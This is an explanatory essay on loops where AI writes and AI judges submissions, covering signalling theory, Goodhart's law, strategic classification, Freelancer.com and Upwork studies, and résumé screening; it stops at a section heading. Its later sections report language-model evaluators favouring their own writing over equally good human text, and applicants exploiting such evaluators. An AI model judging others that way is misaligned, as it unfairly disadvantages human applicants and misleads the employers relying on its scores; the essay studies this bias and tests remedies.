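# When AI judges AI-written submissions: hiring, peer review, grants and content moderation

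## What the loop is and how it could fail

Employers, scientific conferences, research funders and online platforms all have to choose among written submissions. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have used generative AI models to write more and more of these submissions, and the institutions have started using models to read them too.

The loop is easiest to see in hiring. An applicant gives a chatbot a job advert and an old résumé, and it writes a new résumé tailored to the advert. The employer receives several hundred of these, so it uses a second model to score them and pass the top twenty to a recruiter. The applicant hears nothing and guesses that the résumé scored badly. They ask the chatbot for a version that uses more of the advert's vocabulary and send it to the next employer. If that version gets them an interview, they keep it, and friends who hear about it copy it.

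A *generator* is any model, or person using a model, that produces a submission. In this story, it is the applicant with the chatbot. An *evaluator* is any model that scores, ranks, filters or comments on submissions, such as the employer's model. The recruiter is a *human evaluator*. In a *closed loop*, a model writes, a model judges, and the judgment feeds back into what gets written next. Many real arrangements are only *half-closed*, with a model working on one side and people on the other, as when a recruiter reads chatbot letters or a funder uses a model to sort human-written proposals. This distinction matters because most field data on AI-written cover letters concern human employers, and those results may not carry over to an evaluator that reads differently.

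### Why a letter tells an employer anything

A cover letter is useful as evidence of how well its writer would do the job. In *Job Market Signaling*, Michael Spence (1973) explained how that can work even if nobody trusts what the letter says. If good candidates can produce a letter more easily than bad ones, an employer can learn about candidates from who bothered to write one. Spence's own example was education, and he thought the same reasoning applied to admissions, promotions and loans.

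Suppose that 30 of 100 applicants are strong. A strong candidate needs 1 hour to write a good letter, while a weak one needs 4 because they have less to point to and have to work around the gaps. A place on the shortlist is worth 3 hours of effort to every applicant. Strong candidates therefore come out 2 hours ahead by writing the letter, and weak ones would end up 1 hour behind, so only the strong candidates write it. The employer shortlists everyone who sent a good letter, gets 30 strong people, and sees its belief that good letters come from strong candidates confirmed. Spence's model is a loop of this kind. The employer's beliefs determine its offers, the offers determine what applicants do, and the performance of the people hired updates the beliefs. Spence called a set of beliefs self-confirming if the results give the employer no reason to change it.

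Suppose everyone now has a model that cuts the work to 3 minutes for a strong candidate and 12 for a weak one. Strong candidates are still four times faster, but a good letter is worth 3 hours of work, so all 100 applicants send one. The chance that the writer of a good letter is strong drops from 100 percent to 30, which is the share of strong candidates among all applicants. This is *signal collapse*: the letter no longer separates better from worse candidates, because everyone can produce a good one with little effort.

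The letter may well remain in use. If the employer picks 30 names at random from 100 equally good letters, sending one still gives an applicant a 30 percent chance of something worth 3 hours, for an expected value of 54 minutes. An applicant who doesn't send one also looks weak. Spence showed that job requirements can persist in this way even when they convey no information.

Faster writing alone doesn't guarantee that letters stop separating strong candidates from weak ones, though. The employer could in principle ask for sixteen letters. That would take a weak candidate 192 minutes, just over the 3 hours the place is worth, and a strong one 48, so the two groups would separate again. This fails if the model lets everybody write letters equally quickly, because then no number of letters tells the groups apart. It also fails if there is a limit to how much an applicant can show, as when a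 letter already reads perfectly and can't be improved. Spence made this second point with education that comes only in lumps of one or three units, where one unit is too little to deter the weaker group and three is too much to be worthwhile for the stronger group.

When writing gets easier, it can also become a better signal. In the example, weak candidates find letters hard to write because they are weak, but much of what makes writing hard has nothing to do with the job. An excellent engineer may be writing in a third language. Suppose the impression a résumé makes is the sum of ability and fluency, which are unrelated and vary equally from person to person. Ability then accounts for half of the variance in impressions. If a tool halves the spread in fluency, the variance in fluency falls to a quarter of what it was, and ability's share rises to 80 percent.

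A field experiment suggests that something like this happens. In *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) studied nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market and gave some of them help with writing their résumés. The assisted résumés had fewer errors and were easier to read. Employers hired the assisted jobseekers 8 percent more often and at 10 percent higher wages, and Wiles and colleagues found no sign that those employers were less satisfied afterwards. But the tool was nongenerative, so the result is little evidence of what happens when a chatbot supplies the content as well.

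Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) model both possibilities together in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. In their model, applicants' access to generative AI can raise or lower an evaluator's mistakes, depending on how it changes experts' applications compared with everyone else's. They then ran experiments in hiring and start-up investing. According to Columbia Business School, AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4 to 9 percent, a real loss but far short of the total collapse in the letter example.

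### Rules that change what they measure

The employer in Spence's model observes one costly signal, whereas an evaluator that reads résumés combines many features into a score. Applicants who know the score matters will change those features to raise it.

The oldest warning about this is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". Suppose an employer notices that past hires who listed a certain piece of software on their résumés stayed longer, and sets its ranker to reward the software's name. Soon applicants who have never opened the program list it too. This can happen even if the original pattern was real. As Steele (1999) explains in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, such a pattern can still depend on the institutions that were in place when the data were collected.

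Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. They call cases like the software example adversarial, because people influence the measure to serve their own goals. The "regressional" mechanism can occur without anyone behaving badly. If quality and luck contribute equally to the variation in a score, a candidate who scores 10 points above average will typically be only 5 points better than average, because high scorers also tend to have been lucky. A disappointing shortlist is therefore weak evidence that somebody gamed the ranker.

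*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the adversarial case as a game. It starts from the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose pupils, and parents could respond by buying books nobody reads. In the formal version, a player called Jury publishes a rule, and a player called Contestant sees it and changes the input whenever the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose the school wants homes with at least 100 books, a place is worth $200 to a family, and a book costs $4. If the cutoff is 100, a family with only 51 books will spend $196 on 49 more to get in. A school that anticipates this can set the cutoff at 149. A family with 100 books will still pay $196 to reach it, but a family with 99 would have to spend the full $200 a place is worth, so it has no reason to try. The school gets exactly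 the pupils it wanted, but some of their families have to buy as many as 49 extra books to get in.

If the price falls to a cent a book, the cutoff has to rise above 20,000, and a family with a slightly cheaper supplier can beat one that already owned far more books. Language models have similarly made prose easier to produce. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) uses the term *manipulation ability* for how easily someone can make a submission look better than it is. This ability is separate from the submission's real quality, and the family with the cheaper supplier has more of it. Hardt and colleagues point out that keeping the rule secret offers limited protection, because outsiders can often work it out from who gets in.

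*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents the most general of these frameworks, which covers any model whose use changes the data it later receives. In the paper's example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case in which the data change because people respond to the rule. The usual remedy is to retrain on the new data. If this process settles down, it reaches a model that further retraining doesn't change, which the paper calls *performatively stable*. Such a model resembles Spence's self-confirming belief because it fits the data that its own use produced.

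A forecast can be stable without having the lowest average error, as a toy model from the same paper shows. Each case belongs to one of two groups, and the chance of the outcome is one half plus some tilt for one group and one half minus it for the other. The tilt is 0.2 without a forecast, and publishing a forecast adds a fifth of the tilt it predicts. A forecaster who keeps retraining sees a tilt of 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at the stable value of 0.25. The forecast with the lowest average error has a tilt of about 0.33, because a bolder forecast makes outcomes more lopsided and so easier to predict. Similarly, an employer's ranker could keep getting more accurate because applicants become easier to sort by its criteria, even if they are no better at the work.

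The loop is also not guaranteed to settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence when the training objective is well behaved (smooth and strongly convex) and a small change to the model shifts the data only a little. The second condition looks doubtful in a closed loop, because rewriting a résumé takes minutes, so a small change in how the ranker scores résumés could alter thousands of them within days.

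### Four questions to ask of any loop

People who complain that AI has broken hiring or peer review may mean any of four things: written submissions no longer help to tell good candidates or papers from bad ones, evaluators reward the wrong things, submitters and evaluators keep escalating in response to each other, or everybody is worse off. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be true while the other three are false.

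Testing for *signal collapse* means checking whether submissions predict quality less well than they did before language models made writing easy. Quality has to be measured independently of the submission, for example by whether a freelancer finished the job or how a candidate did in a supervised test. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) made this comparison on Freelancer.com and found that tailored applications predicted successful completion before language models but not afterwards. More polished or more similar letters aren't enough to show collapse, because a tool that only removed noise would also produce them. A fall in employers' interest in letters isn't enough either, because employers can misjudge. Even the comparison with outcomes is limited, because nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

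The collapse of a signal can be fairly harmless if employers have other signals to use. On the same platform, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that cover letters lost signalling value while past work experience gained it. The shares of jobs that led to an interview, an award or a completed project were consistent with a market that had adjusted. A signal can collapse in this way without anyone fooling an evaluator or escalating. Cui, Dias and Ye call their reading of welfare preliminary, partly because AI may also erode the signals employers now rely on instead.

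*Evaluator exploitation* means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. To test for it, researchers can change a submission's presentation while keeping its substance fixed, then see whether the score changes. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in scientific publishing, cautions that a change in score shows the evaluator is sensitive to presentation, but not whether the new version was manipulative or just clearer. Deciding that requires an independent check of whether the text became more informative. Looking for intent doesn't settle the question either, because models can favour their own prose without anyone trying to exploit them, a tendency known as self-preference. In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026), a model called Sol chose among candidates with the provider labels removed and picked its own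 319 times out of 320, though some of those may have been better.

Theory gives some idea of when to expect exploitation. The Jury and Contestant game treats every change as gaming, but a real applicant can also take a course and get better at the job. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models both options and finds that everyone who acts at all chooses manipulation once real improvement is hard enough. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) covers people who ask a language model where to put their effort, and it also assumes that real improvement takes more effort than manipulation. A chatbot reduces the effort of rewriting a résumé far more than the effort of acquiring the skills listed on it, so the models suggest that more applicants will choose manipulation. This prediction would fail wherever chatbots taught those skills well enough.

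A ranking can stay useful even when applicants exploit the judge. If a stock phrase adds five points to any résumé and every applicant learns to include it, every score is five points too high but the ranking stays the same. Adding the phrase takes seconds, and an employer who interviews the top twenty still meets the same people and has no reason to change anything.

Wang and colleagues define an *arms race* as a sequence in which one side changes a signal or target the other side cares about, the other side responds, and costs or incentives then shift in a way that can prompt another move. The evidence has to be a dated sequence, with some reason to think that each step responded to the one before. Two trends rising together would not qualify, nor would a demonstration that an attack is possible or an announcement that a conference has banned it. They reviewed 230 publications and institutional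 records and found good evidence for several individual steps (AI-assisted writing and reviewing at scale, working manipulations, new policies), but much less on how authors adapt once a policy is in force.

Escalation can also be harmless. Applicants with chatbots send ten times as many applications, employers start using a model to read them all, and applicants respond by applying even more widely. The letters might all be truthful and the rankings sound. If both tools cost next to nothing, the main effect is that more applications are sent and read.

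*Welfare* is the value of the decisions to everyone affected, less what they all spend on producing and judging submissions. It can't be worked out just from who got hired, because Qian and Yu show that two rules can select the same people but place very different burdens on applicants. The hours that rejected applicants spent are especially easy to miss. In practice, a welfare figure usually comes from an economic model fitted to data, so it depends on that model's assumptions. For example, Galdin and Silbert simulate the disappearance of written signals and find that total surplus falls by 1 percent.

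Welfare can be low even when the signal works perfectly. Spence's original example has two groups of equal size, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. Education teaches nobody anything, and a unit of it costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.2 units and 1 to everyone else, the abler group buys 1.2 units and keeps 1.4 after costs, while the other group buys none and gets 1. Without signalling, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5, so both groups lose from a signal that is completely accurate and that nobody has gamed. In his lecture notes on the model, *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, David Autor ranks the outcome with no schooling highest, because total output is the same in every case.

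That ranking depends on sorting having no value of its own. In the example, a worker produces the same amount whatever the employer knows. If matching people to the right jobs raises output, an accurate signal is worth the resources spent on it, and Spence accepted this objection. The relative size of the groups also matters, because the more able group can be better off with signaling when it is a minority.

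*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) presents a model in which AI assistance can increase the effort candidates spend without changing what the employer learns. In the letter example, suppose a chatbot cuts the time needed to write a good letter from 4 hours to 1 for weak candidates, and from 1 hour to 36 minutes for strong ones. One letter no longer deters weak candidates, and neither do three, because a shortlist place is worth exactly 3 hours of work to them. The employer has to ask for four, so strong candidates spend 2 hours and 24 minutes proving what used to take them an hour. In the same model, if AI leads both groups to send the same thing, welfare rises whenever the effort saved is worth more than the accuracy lost plus the cost of developing the tool.

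## Cover letters on Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT

Freelancer.com is one of the largest online marketplaces for short remote jobs, such as building a website or entering data. Employers post a job description and a budget, and workers reply with a bid (the price they would charge) and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. The platform stores the proposals, bids, winners, ratings and the time of every click, which makes it an unusually good place to check whether written applications stopped being informative after ChatGPT was released.

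Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. To keep the jobs comparable, they included only fixed-price work with a budget of $30 to $250, which left about 61,000 posts and 2.7 million applications. They split the data into periods before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. An algorithm ranks the applicants, mostly by reputation and past performance, and ignores the text of their proposals. A human employer then reads down the list and picks one applicant or none, so this is a half-closed loop.

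### Measuring a two-minute letter

Before ChatGPT, the average proposal was 89 words long. Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time from a worker's first click on the job post to their application. Workers took about a minute and a half on average, and half took 42 seconds or less. About 30 percent of applications have no usable time, probably because some workers read job posts through automated tools that leave no clicks.

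The researchers measured how well each proposal fitted its job post by having a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, answer nine questions about it, scoring each 0, 1 or 2. Five questions concern tailoring: whether the worker had read the post, avoided boilerplate, understood the goal, understood how hard the task was, and offered a plan or a specific question. The other four concern general quality: relevant skills, evidence of experience, clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring questions count double, and the total is scaled to run from 0 to 18. If a proposal differs by less than 4 percent from another by the same worker, its tailoring marks drop to zero. A form letter with full marks for general quality therefore scores about 5.1, almost exactly the average before ChatGPT.

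In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. The researchers did this grading afterwards, so it did not affect who got the work.

Before ChatGPT, employers favored proposals with higher scores. A score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where the average winning bid was $113. Nearly all of this effect came from tailoring. When Galdin and Silbert tested the two groups of questions separately, a one standard deviation increase in tailoring helped as much as a $27 lower bid, while the same increase in general quality helped as much as a bid less than $7 lower.

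Employers were probably willing to pay for a good paraphrase of their own job post because tailoring took effort, and workers who made the effort also did the job better. When the same worker spent longer on a proposal, it tended to score higher. Among hired workers, those whose proposals scored one standard deviation higher were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish with five stars. With price, reputation and country held constant, accounting for time spent removed about two fifths of the remaining link between score and rating. These results cover only hired workers, which probably makes the link look weaker than it was, since a worker who won with a lazy proposal usually had some other strength.

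### The premium falls

In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced its own AI writing tool. With one click, workers on certain paid plans could get a proposal based on the job description and their profile. Employers couldn't see who had used it. The tool's proposals averaged 155 words and scored an average of 11.9 out of 18, more than twice the old average. Workers used it for 14 percent of applications in the period after ChatGPT's release, and an unknown number of others pasted in text from ChatGPT.

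Within months of ChatGPT's release, employers were giving less weight to a proposal's score. Before the release, three extra points predicted a 30 to 40 percent higher chance of winning the job. That figure soon started to fall, and it dropped to about 10 percent after the platform launched its tool. By the last four months of the data, in 2024, a standard deviation of score was worth $15, down from $26. Scores had also become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points, and the effect of each point on employers' choices had fallen by almost two thirds.

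That wider spread means the proposals had not all started to look the same, which would have been the simplest explanation. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they gave the difference less weight.

They had good reason to, because after ChatGPT a proposal's score no longer predicted whether the worker would finish with five stars. The later sample is small (1,659 hires, against 8,185 before), but the estimated effect per point is almost exactly zero, and the margin of error rules out an effect even a third as large as the old one. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted a five-star job nearly as well as before. But employers can see only the text, and among proposals from the AI tool, those that took more time tended to have lower scores.

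The evidence fits signal collapse better than the rival explanation that AI made coding ability less important, at least for these jobs up to mid-2024. If a weak coder with a chatbot can now deliver a decent website, employers would pay less for evidence of ability even if proposals still provided it. But the time spent on an application should then also have become a worse predictor of how the job went, and it barely did.

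The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and an application's chance of success fell by more than half. Easier writing is an obvious possible cause, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from those of other changes over the same period.

### Working out ability from bids and effort

For the same reason, the comparison can't show who lost work because letters stopped being informative. AI also changed what coders can do and which jobs employers outsource. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT, fitted it to the data, and then removed the signal from the model.

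Each worker in the model has two hidden traits. One is their cost, *c*, the lowest payment they would accept for the job. The other is their ability, *a*. The worker chooses a bid, *b*, and an amount of effort to put into the proposal, *e*. If *P*(*b*, *e*) is the chance of winning with that bid and effort, the worker picks the combination that makes this as large as possible:

*P*(*b*, *e*) × (*b* − *c*) − *e*² / (2 exp(*a*))

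The first part is the expected profit from the job. The second is the cost of writing the proposal, which workers incur whether or not they win. As in Spence's model, this cost is lower for more able workers. More effort produces a higher score on average, though luck also affects the score. The employer estimates ability from the worker's score and public profile, then weighs that estimate along with the bid and personal taste.

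The researchers could observe bids, effort and winners, so they could estimate *P* and use it to infer the hidden traits. Suppose a worker bids $150 and has a 2 percent chance of winning, and each extra dollar would cut that chance by 0.02 percentage points. Bidding a dollar more would gain the worker 2 cents on average but lose them 0.02 percent of their profit from the job. If $150 is the best possible bid, the gain and the loss must be equal, so the profit is $100 and the worker's cost is $50.

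Effort works the same way. If another minute of writing would raise this worker's chance by 0.3 percentage points, that minute is worth 30 cents. The worker stopped there, so another minute must also have cost them about 30 cents. If a second worker faces the same trade-off but writes for twice as long before stopping, they must find writing easier, which counts as higher ability in the model.

"Ability" in this model is therefore an inference from how long workers were willing to spend on proposals, and nobody tested it directly. It does predict five-star completion among workers who got jobs, which gives it some support. The model also treats every job in isolation, which is a weakness because a new worker may take a badly paid job to earn a first review. This probably explains why more than a quarter of workers have a negative estimated cost, which would mean they were willing to pay to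 work.

According to the estimates, employers would pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher. Proposals were a good guide to ability, with a correlation of 0.55 between a proposal's score and the worker's ability. Public information about workers (country, reputation and speed of response) explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. More able workers tended to have somewhat higher costs, with a correlation of 0.19.

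### Hiring with the signal removed

In the simulation, writing takes no effort. Anyone can send a perfectly tailored proposal, so employers learn nothing from proposals. Workers choose only their bids, and employers assume that each worker has the average ability of workers with similar profiles. Everything else stays as it was before ChatGPT.

| Outcome | Simulated change |
|---|---|
| Hiring rate of the ablest fifth of workers | down 19 percent |
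| Hiring rate of the least able fifth | up 14 percent |
| Average winning bid | down 5 percent, from $108 to $103 |
| Share of jobs that employers fill | down 1.5 percent |
| Workers' surplus | down 4 percent |
| Employers' surplus | up by less than 1 percent |
| Total surplus | down 1 percent |

These effects come from a simulation that removes the signal entirely, so they don't measure ChatGPT's effect on Freelancer.com. In 2024, employers there still paid something for tailored proposals, and AI had also changed the work itself.

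Able workers with high costs lose the most, with their hiring rate falling by 24 percent. They used to win jobs by showing that they were worth the price. The least able workers with the highest costs have the largest proportional gain, 39 percent, although they are still rarely hired.

The loss can be as small as 1 percent despite such a large reshuffle because the less able workers who get hired also need less money to do the job. In a hypothetical example, two workers apply to build a website. The abler one would build a site worth $200 to the employer and needs at least $100 to do it. The other would build one worth $150 and needs at least $60. With informative proposals, the abler worker wins at a price of $150, and worker and employer each gain $50. Without them, the other worker wins at $95 and gains $35, while the employer gains $55, slightly more than before because the price is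 lower. The abler worker has lost the job, but the total gain has fallen only from $100 to $90.

The same thing happens across the simulated market. Employers fill almost as many jobs as before, so most of what some workers lose goes to other workers. Employers hire less able workers but pay them less. Workers also save the time they used to spend writing proposals, which makes up for part of their loss.

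The small total loss depends on the details of this market. If abler workers had lower costs than everyone else, price competition would lead employers to hire them even without letters, and the loss would be smaller. These jobs typically last hours or days, so the loss could be larger where a bad hire is harder to undo. The model also keeps the pool of applicants fixed, so it doesn't account for good workers who might leave the platform after repeatedly losing jobs.

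### Workers with and without the tool

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye studied the same platform using a different comparison. Freelancer.com launched the AI tool without warning and only for certain membership plans, so the researchers could compare how outcomes changed for workers with and without access (difference-in-differences). Their data cover about 5.5 million proposals for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by keyword overlap between the proposal and the job post.

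Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations, and the best writers gained 27 percent less than the worst. It also appeared to raise the chance of a callback (a private chat with the employer) by 3.6 percentage points, about half the usual rate of 7 percent. That estimate is statistically weak, and the benefit of having access faded after two months, although the proposals stayed just as tailored. Employers may have learned to recognise proposals written with the tool. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool became available, so the result relies on the assumption that GPT-4's effects had settled by then.

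Workers with the tool were competing for the same jobs as workers without it, so a gain for those with it isn't necessarily a gain for workers as a whole. Across the market, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51 percent after the launch, and the link between tailoring and job offers weakened by 79 percent.

Only about 17 percent of proposals after the launch came from the tool, but in Cui, Dias and Ye's model it did so much damage because employers can't tell which proposals those are. Suppose the tool adds 2 points to a proposal's quality, and half of a group of proposals that look equally good came from it. A sensible employer will then mark down every proposal in the group by a point, including those by people who write well without AI.

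Most users barely edited the tool's draft, and more than three quarters sent the proposal within a minute. When the same worker spent an extra three and a half minutes editing, the chance of an offer was 0.3 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about half the average offer rate for such proposals. The editing may not have caused the increase, because people probably edit more when a job suits them. But the result fits Galdin and Silbert's finding that time spent on an application is still informative about the worker. Employers may notice some signs of effort that neither measure of tailoring captures.

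Reputation became more important as tailoring lost its value. Cui, Dias and Ye found that the link between a worker's review score and callbacks rose by 5 percent, though the link with final offers didn't change. The shift looks larger in Galdin and Silbert's estimates, where a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation was worth the same as bidding $28 less before ChatGPT and $46 less afterwards.

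A steady hiring rate doesn't show that employers are still finding the right people. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, employers fill nearly as many jobs as before, but the most able fifth of workers are hired almost a fifth less often. This is a reason to be cautious about Cui, Dias and Ye's reading of the steady hiring rates of 2023 as a sign that the market had adjusted.

Relying on reputation also makes it harder to get started. In the simulation, workers with no previous jobs on the platform get hired about 7 percent less often once the signal disappears, while workers with the best reputations gain 2 percent. Cui, Dias and Ye expect worse effects in markets that lack other credible signals. First-time job seekers and college applicants, for example, have no customer reviews to show.

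### Why other studies found something different

Help with résumés raised hiring in Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton's experiment. This seems to conflict with the Freelancer.com findings, but the two tools did different things. The résumé tool mostly corrected spelling and grammar, which made applicants easier to understand without faking interest in the job. Freelancer.com's tool wrote the cover letter, which had been a sign of effort. The experiment also compared people who got help with people who didn't, and the advantage it found can shrink or disappear once everyone has help, as the fading callbacks on Freelancer.com suggest.

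The 4 to 9 percent loss of screening accuracy in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* isn't comparable with the 51 percent from Freelancer.com. The first figure measures how often evaluators judge people correctly using all the information they have, while the second measures how much weight one feature of a letter carries. An employer can ignore letters and still judge applicants nearly as well if the rest of the application is informative enough. The evaluators in Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright's experiments also knew whether an applicant had used AI, as Cui, Dias and Ye point out, so they could discount only the AI-assisted applications.

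Cowgill and his colleagues also found that AI made screening *more* accurate for applicants from non-English-speaking countries, as their model allows, probably because it revealed expertise that poor English had hidden. The same didn't happen on Freelancer.com, even though many of its coders live in countries where most people don't speak English as a first language, probably because employers there had never paid much for good English. They paid for signs that an applicant had read the job post, and the tool could produce those for anyone.

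*Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with job seekers and recruiters that access to a language model improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in the standard parts of the letter, which matter less to recruiters. The letters had fewer grammatical errors, but longer words made them harder to read. According to the trial's registration, *Cover Letter Evaluations and LLMs* (Abbas Nejad, 2024), the recruiters who rated these letters didn't know which applicants had used a model. When recruiters learned about AI use, they put more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

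This is consistent with the Freelancer.com results, where general quality had never mattered much. A chatbot that improves only the standard paragraphs does not change the informative part of a letter. Freelancer.com's tool had access to the job post and the worker's profile, so it could write that part too.

The most recent evidence comes from Upwork, a similar platform. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 workers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They had no cover letters, so they studied workers' profiles. For each quarter, they used four kinds of information to predict how many contracts a worker would get: the worker's self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate. They split each prediction into contributions from the four by averaging how much each one added to every possible combination of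 the others. They then compared fields where AI can do much of the work, such as translation, with fields where it can do little.

After ChatGPT, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8 percent in the most exposed fields relative to unexposed ones, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1 percent. In the last year of data, the fall was 10.1 percent and the rise 1.8 percent. Signal collapse could explain why self-descriptions count for less, since a chatbot can write them, but it's a poor explanation for credentials and past reviews, which a chatbot can't easily change.

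Siddiq and Zhang argue that AI is turning labour into a commodity. If a weak translator with a chatbot does nearly as well as a strong one, clients have less reason to pay for the strong one, even when there is good evidence of their skill. In line with this, workers with strong profiles lost part of their lead in the exposed fields, and by the last year demand had also shifted towards cheaper workers.

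Much of the 7.8 percent decline reflects clients hiring fewer people in the most exposed fields, because the four contributions have to add up to predicted demand, and demand fell by about 7 percent there. The rise in price is more informative because it went against the overall fall. Siddiq and Zhang also had only a March 2026 snapshot of profiles, so they had to assume that self-descriptions, credentials and rates had been much the same in earlier years.

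Reputation became more important on Freelancer.com and less important in the exposed fields on Upwork. Both results can be right, because Galdin and Silbert compared coding jobs before and after ChatGPT, while Siddiq and Zhang compared different fields and used data that run almost two years longer. Employers may have relied more on reputation when letters stopped being informative, then cared less about differences between workers as the models got better at the work. If so, uninformative letters will hurt employers less over time, but skilled freelancers won't regain their old premium by finding a better way to prove their skill.

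## Language models that screen résumés written by language models

On Freelancer.com, a human employer still reads the proposals, but elsewhere software often does the first screening. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90 percent of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, though that figure isn't specific to language models. Many of the figures that are specific to them come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) cites two surveys by ResumeBuilder.com, a résumé-writing site that gains if job seekers believe either one. The site claimed in 2023 that 3 in 4 job seekers who wrote their résumé with ChatGPT got an interview, and in 2024 that 7 in 10 companies would use AI in hiring the following year.

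Large employers had good reason to automate résumé screening even before chatbots. Between 2018 and 2022, the positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied received an average of 2,404 applications each. At two minutes per application, a recruiter would need two full working weeks to screen that many. Chatbots make applying even easier, and they probably contributed to the surge in applications on Freelancer.com. If an employer responds to that growth by screening with a language model, the model may end up judging applications that a language model wrote.

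### Two summaries of the same person

Xu, Li and Jiang tested what happens when the same model writes and screens résumés. They started with 2,245 résumés from the résumé-building site LiveCareer.com, written by job seekers in 24 occupations before chatbots were common. They removed the short summary of the candidate from each résumé and had a model write a new one of 30 to 80 words based on the rest. They did this with nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.

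Each model then compared the human summary with its own, presented in random order, and chose the stronger candidate. It was given no job advert and nothing else from the résumé. In the February 2026 version of the paper, eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, choosing them more often than the human ones by 26 to 98 percentage points.

Some of that gap could be deserved, because a model may simply write a clearer summary. Xu and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that accounts for measurable features of the two texts, such as length, tone, vocabulary and similarity to the rest of the résumé. What remains is a coefficient, *β*, for the evaluator having written the text itself. They convert it into a bias:

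bias = exp(*β*) / (1 + exp(*β*)) − 1 / (1 + exp(*β*))

The first term is the chance that the model picks its own summary when the two texts match on every measured feature, and the second is the chance that it picks the human one. For GPT-4o, *β* is 2.305, so it would pick its own summary about 91 percent of the time and the human one about 9 percent, a bias of 82 percent. The other large models and GPT-4o-mini had biases of 67 percent or more. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, had a bias of 28 percent, and the smallest LLaMA had none.

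A regression can adjust only for measured variables. In one of the paper's examples, the human-written summary mentions a friendly attitude and skill with network problems. GPT-4o's summary of the same person lists two languages, a degree and four past jobs, all taken from elsewhere in the résumé. The second summary contains more information about the candidate, so it may be sensible for an evaluator that sees only the summaries to prefer it.

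A second version of the experiment helps with this problem. Xu and colleagues told the models only to polish the human summary, without adding or removing facts. By the same formula, GPT-4o's bias drops from 82 to 49 percent, which suggests that much of the original bias came from the extra information. LLaMA 3.3-70B's bias falls only from 79 to 69 percent.

The researchers also had 18 people each judge 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B consistently chose their own summaries even when people thought the human-written one was better. An applicant who uses the same model as the employer can therefore get a higher score without being a better candidate or presenting themselves more clearly. That counts as evaluator exploitation, even if the applicant only wanted help with the writing.

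To estimate the effect on shortlists, Xu and colleagues simulated 30 hiring rounds in each of the 24 occupations. In each round, five candidates entered twice, once with the human summary and once with the one the evaluator wrote. The evaluator picked the best four of the ten entries. Without bias, two of the four would be AI-written on average. Across the three evaluators, AI-written summaries were 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and car repair.

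As with the writing tool on Freelancer.com, this is an advantage only over people who don't use AI. If the model wrote all ten summaries, four would still get through.

Xu and colleagues tried two simple remedies. In the first, they told the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they took a majority vote among the evaluator and two small LLaMA models that showed little or no self-preference.

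| Evaluator | Bias without a remedy | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 percent | 61 percent | 30 percent |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79 percent | 30 percent | 23 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 percent | 60 percent | 29 percent |

The vote is less impressive than it looks, because replacing the two small models with coin flips would also reduce bias. The two coins would overrule GPT-4o a quarter of the time. This would halve the model's bias to 41 percent, but also halve any preference it had for better candidates. The smaller of the two LLaMA models may not be much better than a coin, because its choices were almost unrelated to the text features in the regression. Xu and colleagues report how biased the panel was, but not how well it recognised good résumés.

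All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, several generations behind the ones employers can buy now, so the exact percentages are unlikely to apply to current models. The general pattern may still hold, depending partly on what causes it.

### A taste for AI writing in general

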